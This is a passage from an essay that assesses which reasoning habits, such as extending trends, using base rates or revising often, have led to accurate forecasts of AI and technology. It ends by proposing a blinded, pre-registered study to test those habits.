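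He then went too far by suggesting that computers might be near the limit of their abilities, and that nobody could work directly towards building intelligent machines from digital computers. He had found real obstacles, but did not foresee that researchers would invent ways around them. As a result, the same argument led him to good forecasts for the next few years and a very bad one for the following decades.

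Armstrong and colleagues draw the uncomfortable conclusion that, by any reasonable standard available at the time, people should have trusted the Dartmouth organisers over Dreyfus. Their main advice is to prefer an explicit model to an expert's intuition, and they use Kurzweil as an example. They are impressed that volunteers rated about 42% of his very specific predictions for 2009 as at least weakly true, but his own much higher count suggests that he learns little from his mistakes. They would therefore rely on his trend in computing power more than on his judgement.

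They also propose testing a trend before relying on it, by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would still exist. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, probably passes, since many companies were working on it and could have switched methods. Kurzweil's broader law, which puts the evolution of life on the same accelerating curve as technology, fails because one more asteroid could have shifted the dates by millions of years. The test would not have caught every bad trend, though, since the rising speed of aircraft would probably have passed it in 1967.

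### Trends and slowdowns

Capability forecasts have been most accurate when they extended a measured trend. Extending METR's faster trend from March 2025 would have given a time horizon within about 20% of the one METR measured twenty months later. The computing forecasts in *The Year 2000* show that this method can also work over 33 years.

Costs follow trends in many industries. MIT News' *How to predict the progress of technology* describes a comparison of formulas on data from 62 of them, including beer, aluminium and solar cells. Moore's law, in the general form of a steady fall in cost over time, did well, but Wright's law did slightly better. It makes cost depend on how much an industry has produced so far:

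cost = constant × (cumulative production)^(−w).

If *w* is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by about 20%. A forecaster who uses this formula has to consider whether production will keep growing, which gives some warning of when the trend might slow. *Futurism's Track Record* similarly recommends tracking the inputs to innovation as well as elapsed time.

Extrapolating a trend can also produce a bad forecast. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler pointed out that top travel speeds had risen from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 400 in 1938 and 800 in 1958, and implied that such growth would continue. Airliners today fly no faster than they did then. Even trends that last are less helpful for forecasting products. In 1998 Dixon correctly expected phone lines to keep getting cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005.

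Armstrong and colleagues argue that extending trends works for forecasting goals that need "grind", where many people's efforts average out, but not goals that need new insight. Their example of a goal needing insight, in 2014, was proving the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2026, Williams reported a proof by a mathematician working with Claude. This blurs the distinction, because steady work on better models contributed to the insight. Extending the trend in AI's mathematics scores would have given some warning of the proof, but not its date.

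Assuming that a fast trend will return to its old rate has mostly made forecasts of AI capability less accurate. It made many of Todd's forecasts too low over one or two years. The assumption causes larger errors over longer periods, as when Cotra assumed slower algorithmic progress than was reported in the one study she had.

The habit worked for computer chips around 2000. Luu recalls that manufacturers were briefly improving chips faster than the industry's own plan, and Kurzweil took this as a sign that growth would keep accelerating. Engineers correctly expected the burst to end because they knew which physical limits were approaching. Todd, by contrast, had no particular reason to expect a slowdown except that progress had once been slower.

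### Base rates and obstacles

Base rates from older technologies helped Brooks with driverless taxis, but forecasts based on them would have badly underestimated how fast people took up ChatGPT. Manufacturing forecasts have also been wrong in both directions. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2007) reviewed five decades of them for the United States. Systems for linking factory machines fell short of expectations in the 1980s, while the internet spread much faster than expected in the 1990s. Over short periods, base rates are most useful for products that depend on new equipment, regulators or reorganised workplaces. Assuming slow change has worked badly for capability forecasts, as the superforecasters found with the MATH benchmark.

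Arguments that some missing ingredient blocks progress have a similar split. Marcus was right in 2022 that language models were unreliable, and his warning was useful to anyone planning a product that had to be reliable, but he was wrong to suggest that progress had stalled. Such arguments tend to weaken with time, because identifying a real obstacle also shows researchers what to work on. Some hold up for longer. Someone who said in 2016 that robots would be slow to learn to fold laundry because they lacked a good sense of touch would have been right for ten years.

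### Demonstrations, routes and companies

The makers of driverless cars went badly wrong when they treated a demonstration as a product. The same habit would have led to an accurate forecast for GPT-3, which Brooks thought unfit for any serious product less than two years before ChatGPT. The difference is probably that a person can ignore a chatbot's silly answer and ask again, while a driverless car's mistake can cause a crash. The habit does no harm in capability forecasts, because the demonstration is usually what is being predicted.

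A forecast that also specifies the exact technology can be wrong in one more way. In a book published in 1981, the physicist Gerard O'Neill argued that someone could safely have predicted the car before the invention of the petrol engine, because steam would also have worked. The journalists who promoted Facebook's chatbots in 2016 backed one technology, and it was the wrong one. Kaku made the same mistake over a longer period. In 1997 he expected the usual way of printing circuits to reach its limits, and microprocessors to be obsolete by 2020 as computers moved to light, molecules or DNA, but chip makers found ways to continue with silicon.

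Microsoft's memos are a counterexample. They named the web browser as a platform that could become more important than any operating system, and identified the protocols it would use. A specific forecast like this is also far more useful than a safe one like Brooks's, which predicted a "next big thing" without naming it.

### Knowledge and revision

Close knowledge of the field seems to help people forecast near-term capability. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, specialists assigned the surprising AI results about two and a half times as high a probability as superforecasters did. Luu recalls that by 2012 quite a few people at Google thought deep learning was worth an enormous investment, though people can easily remember such views as more prescient than they were.

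Knowing the technology isn't enough to forecast products accurately. Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, said there was "no chance" of the iPhone gaining significant market share, although Luu thinks he had information as good as his predecessors had in the 1990s. Long-range forecasts have a poor record even for capability. Examples include the Dartmouth organisers' forecasts and AI researchers' 2016 forecast that AI would take fifty years to prove publishable theorems.

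Frequent revision helped Steinhardt, whose forecasts were much better after his first bad miss. But people can change a date without changing the reasoning behind it. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that by 2011 life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, 18 years later than his original forecast.

Forecasters can also overcorrect for past errors, as O'Neill did. He studied earlier futurists carefully, noticed that they had underestimated spaceflight, and expected many space colonies by about 2010. Forecasters who raise all their AI predictions because a run of earlier ones turned out too low could repeat his mistake.

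| Habit | Short-run record | Long-run record | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a measured trend | Good for AI capability, mixed for products | Good for computing, poor for transport and materials | Moderate |
| Assuming a fast trend will slow to its old rate | Poor for AI capability since 2024, good for chips around 2000 | Poor for algorithmic progress | Weak, since it rests on a few trends |
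| Using base rates from other technologies | Good for driverless taxis, poor for chatbots and benchmarks | Mixed for adoption | Moderate for products, weak otherwise |
| Arguing that a missing ingredient blocks progress | Good for products, mixed for capability | Poor for language and mathematics, good so far for robots' hands | Weak |
| Treating a demonstration as a product | Poor for cars, good for chatbots | Almost no evidence | Moderate for products where mistakes are costly |
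| Naming the exact route or company | Poor for the 2016 chatbots | Poor for Kaku, good for Microsoft | Weak in cases, stronger in logic |
| Knowing the field closely | Good for AI capability, mixed for products | Mixed | Moderate at short range, weak at long range |
| Revising often | Good for benchmark scores | Unclear, because later revisions are also shorter forecasts | Weak |

### How to test the habits properly

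The comparisons behind this table are small, and people made nearly all of them after they knew the outcome. They are also vulnerable to selection bias. Luu admits that he chose his accurate forecasters from memory, and we read Dreyfus today partly because he turned out to be right about so much.

People can describe the same habit of reasoning differently depending on the result, calling it "following the trend" when extending a curve works and "naive extrapolation" when it fails. They are just as tempted to assume that someone who was right must have understood the field deeply.

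A better study would start with dated forecasts, chosen by a rule that ignores how famous or successful they were. It could take every forecast with a written explanation from certain surveys, newspapers and forecasting sites between 2015 and 2025, and keep only those whose deadlines have passed. It would need similar numbers of forecasts about capability, products and adoption, at both short and long horizons.

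Language models could help to collect predictions. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer gave one of Asimov's articles to an OpenAI model in early 2025. The model found ten of the fourteen predictions that Arb had identified, and it gave seven of those ten the same score as Arb did. But the number of predictions it found varied between 12 and 17 from run to run, so people would still have to check the results.

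One group of judges would then read only the explanations and record which habits each forecaster used. They should not know who wrote the forecast or whether it came true. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a reader who already knows the author should imagine that someone else wrote the forecast, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber. Hiding the outcome is harder, because the judges will already know that AI improved quickly. The organisers could replace "AI" and the benchmark's name with neutral labels, or use obscure questions. A second group of judges, who never see the explanations, would decide which forecasts came true.

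Two judges should code every explanation, and the organisers should check that they agree more often than chance would produce. The usual measure is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two judges each find a habit in 20% of explanations. They would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.2² + 0.8²), so agreement on 85% of cases gives a κ of only 0.53. A habit that judges can't recognise reliably, such as "deep understanding", would have to be dropped or defined more precisely.

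The analysis should compare people who answered the same question on the same day. This removes differences in question difficulty and stops frequent revisers from gaining because their latest forecasts are closer to the event. Detecting the effect of a habit would still take many forecasts. Suppose a habit improves the average Brier score from 0.20 to 0.17, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.25. An 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level requires about 1,100 independent forecasts with the habit and as many without it. The real number would be higher, because a single surprise can affect many forecasts, which are then not independent. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) likewise advise tournament organisers to start with thousands of forecasters if they have the resources.

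Eight habits, three objects and two horizons make 48 comparisons, of which two or three would look significant by chance even if no habit made a difference. The organisers should therefore publish a list of the few comparisons they care about most before they see any scores. The first could be whether continuing a trend improves capability forecasts more than product forecasts.

An archive of past forecasts can't show that a habit causes accuracy, because people who extend trends may also be better informed. Organisers could test for causation by randomly assigning forecasters either to extend the past trend or to list the obstacles before answering, then scoring both groups on the same questions. This would take about a year for short horizons. For long ones, the best available method is to have judges classify the reasoning in today's explanations before anyone knows the outcome, then wait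 to score the forecasts.
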